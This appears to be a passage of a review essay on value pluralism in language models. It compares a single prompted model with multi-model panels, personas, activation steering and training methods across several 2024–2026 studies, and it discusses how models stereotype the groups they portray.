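A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on preference pairs with DPO, the win rates were:

| Target value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, answers written together |
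|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The experiment covered four values, four ways of learning and two sizes of model, for a total of 32 combinations. In 31 of them, answers that one model wrote together beat answers from 21 models, although a few of the gaps were small. The exception was the smaller Llama when it learned survival values from ten examples in its prompt.

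This result is about training datasets, not the answers a user would get from one model or a panel. The 21 models had no instruction to express diverse values, and only a few of them answered each request. So the experiment shows that asking for diverse values can matter more than adding models that answer in their usual way, but not whether several models given the same instruction would do better than one.

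The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well a model learned the judge's idea of traditional values, which may differ from that of traditional people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the benefit on only two broad dimensions of value.

Still, the results imply that models can express views they don't offer by default. Some of the similarity between models therefore comes from their defaults, which a prompt can change.

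### Comparisons with more than one model

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made an equal comparison, which most studies of panels lack. They gave 18 open models open-ended requests, such as telling a joke, and allowed 50 answers per request. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach.

| Source of the 50 answers | Curated requests | Requests from real users |
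|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 47.0% | 23.8% |
| Two best models, 25 answers each | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| A random model for each request | 37.5% | 18.1% |
| The best model for each request, chosen with hindsight | 59.6% | 33.0% |

Splitting the answers between two models made little difference. Picking the right model for each request would help much more, but the figures that assume picking with hindsight are too optimistic, since the highest of 18 scores is partly luck. A router that had to choose in advance reached 26.3% on the real users' requests. The researchers also found that a model's answers varied most when one prompt asked for all of them. Most of these requests don't concern values, and models might complement each other more or less on requests that do.

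For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays by people on 195 public debate questions from the *New York Times*. They asked each of five leading models to write as many essays on each question as people had, with arguments as varied as possible. A single model covered 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people made, and the five together covered 73.9%. However, the five models together wrote five times as many essays as one model, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from using different models.

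The five models clearly overlapped in the arguments they found. If each had found 52% of the arguments independently of the others, together they would have found about 97%. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, only one of the five models argued that standards of hygiene vary between cultures.

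Asking for variety also lowered validity. When the models weren't asked for it, 77% of their main arguments matched something a person had written, compared with 48% to 60% when they were. These percentages understate true validity, because each debate had only about five human writers and other people may well hold the unmatched views. Variety is also a poor substitute for coverage. Gemini's arguments repeated one another less than people's did, yet they covered only 55% of what people said.

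*More Is Not More* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, compares one model writing over several turns with several agents. Both methods produced more varied opinions than a single call, and neither was clearly better. But they reached markedly different opinions, which is a reason to combine the methods. A prompt that asked for wide coverage produced more opinions without spreading them further apart, so the simple instruction that worked for Zhang and colleagues may not work everywhere.

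### Invented characters and steered values

Two other methods keep the structure of Modular Pluralism but replace its six community models. Ethos, which Zhong and colleagues designed for healthcare, uses characters instead. For each situation, a language model invents six, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the case. One is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and feels a duty to reduce harm to the population. A model then writes a comment as each character, and the main model summarises the comments.

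Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They start with 31 values, including tradition, fairness, karma and honour, and a separate model picks the six most relevant to the situation. For each value, they compare the activations that two texts about the same scenario produce, one expressing the value and one opposing it. Many such pairs give a direction v for that value. While the model writes a comment, a program changes its activations h to

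h + λv

where λ sets the strength of the push. Steering towards benevolence, for instance, changes what the model writes about killing every mosquito.

Both studies used the health test on which Modular Pluralism had done badly. The scores are the share of listed values that the final answer mentions:

| Main model | Plain answer | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
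| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 39.1% |

Ethos and VISPA both beat the six community models every time, but Ethos did worse than a plain answer with Gemma and ChatGPT. Neither study compares its method with a simple request for diverse values. In Shetty and colleagues' results, that request covered more than Ethos with Llama 3 8B, Gemma and ChatGPT, and less than VISPA with all four main models that have both scores. VISPA therefore has the stronger results, but the test suits it, because VISPA picks from a list of named values and the test rewards answers that mention named values.

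On general questions, the advantage over community models is less certain. With Llama 2 13B, Ethos covered 30.0% of values and VISPA 30.3%. Both scores are well above the 22.2% from the rerun of Modular Pluralism, but only slightly above its original score of 29.4%.

Both methods sometimes use more than one model. In Ethos, DeepSeek-R1 invents the characters, and Qwen2.5 7B or DeepSeek-V3 writes their comments. In VISPA, a steered Llama model writes the comments even when ChatGPT summarises them. Both methods avoid training a separate model for each community.

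### Training one model to list many views

Fu and colleagues trained a single model to give several views without being asked. The model first learns from 16,000 examples to list perspectives and then summarise them. It then writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A response can earn up to 1.5 points for covering a reference list, up to 0.3 for distinctness and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

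The main difficulty is stopping one vague sentence from earning credit for several views. A statement such as "people have a right to safety" might resemble three of five listed perspectives and score 3/5. Each statement therefore counts toward at most one perspective, and only if the two are each other's closest match. Without this rule, the score on questions with five listed perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage raised distinctness from 97.7% to 99.0% but lowered the coverage score to 43.7.

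Training helped all four small models, though much more on the researchers' own test than on their adjusted version of OvertonBench:

| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |

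Every trained model scored above Modular Pluralism's 39.2 on the researchers' own test, but two scored below its 0.389 on OvertonBench. One of those two is the 3-billion-parameter model that the paper highlights for outperforming Modular Pluralism by 19% on the first test.

One likely reason is that a language model wrote the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed. The trained models may have learned to reproduce the range of opinion that a language model generates. If the reference perspectives leave out a community's view, training doesn't reward the models for expressing it.

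### How faithfully one model portrays others

The best argument for separate models is that one model's portrayal of a group may be a stereotype. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 also answered, with prompts telling them to take on each identity.

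For some groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The researchers tested answers about what life is like as a member of each group, using six measures of similarity and four models, which made 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote as if blindness determined a person's politics. When giving views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

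Wang and colleagues trace this to training. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which flattens differences within a group. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to what members of the group wrote, but differences remained. The models tested are old, though newer ones that learn from the same kind of text could have the same problem.

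The researchers explicitly exclude models trained on text that is linked to its authors' identity. A community model is meant to be such a model, learning members' views from what they write instead of inferring them from what others write about them. But this advantage depends on who wrote the texts. Modular Pluralism trained half of its community models on partisan news, which is written by journalists and may not reflect how their readers think.

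Stereotyping also affects some groups more than others. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), when five models described themselves as Middle Eastern or Hispanic people, the descriptions varied less than those for other ethnic groups and contained more words that marked the group as different. A panel with one persona per group could therefore look balanced but give some groups a much narrower range of views.

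Even detailed information about real people adds little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. An accuracy of 1 means that the model's answers match the person's exactly:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
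|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the simulated answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a median adjusted correlation of only 0.028 at the individual level, across 12 experimental comparisons using twins built from the same data.

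These low correlations matter less for coverage than they seem to. If a model attributes Anna's opinion to Ben and Ben's to Anna, it is wrong about both, but it still expresses both opinions. A lack of spread does hurt coverage, and the simulated people in Peng and colleagues' studies varied less than the real ones. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated answers about trust in the health care system clustered near the middle, and on two questions they showed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than real people's answers. A panel of such personas would probably miss the patients who distrust doctors most, whose views are especially important to include in an answer about vaccines or organ donation.

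*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) finds that, in book reviews, personas covered more of the topics people raised than random sampling did. Coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower, which suggests that a model can mention the right topics without expressing what people think about them.

### Views a model has never learned

Prompts, personas and activation steering can only bring out what a model has already learned. Suppose a small religious community has its own rule about organ donation that appears nowhere in the model's training text. If a prompt asks for that community's view, the model will probably guess based on better-known religions, no matter how many answers are requested.

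Supplying the missing text doesn't always require a second model. A developer could put the community's own writing in the prompt, which is cheaper than training and easier to update. The digital twin results suggest that a model may make little use of such material, although the twins were given 500 survey answers, which are quite different from a clearly stated rule. Training a separate model on the community's writing may work better if the training is strong enough to change what the model says.

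A researcher could compare a single model with a panel of differently aligned models by giving both the same request for diverse views, collecting the same number of answers from each, and asking members of each community whether any answer represents them. A third condition, in which the single model also reads the texts used to train the panel, would show whether any benefit comes from using separate models or only from the texts.
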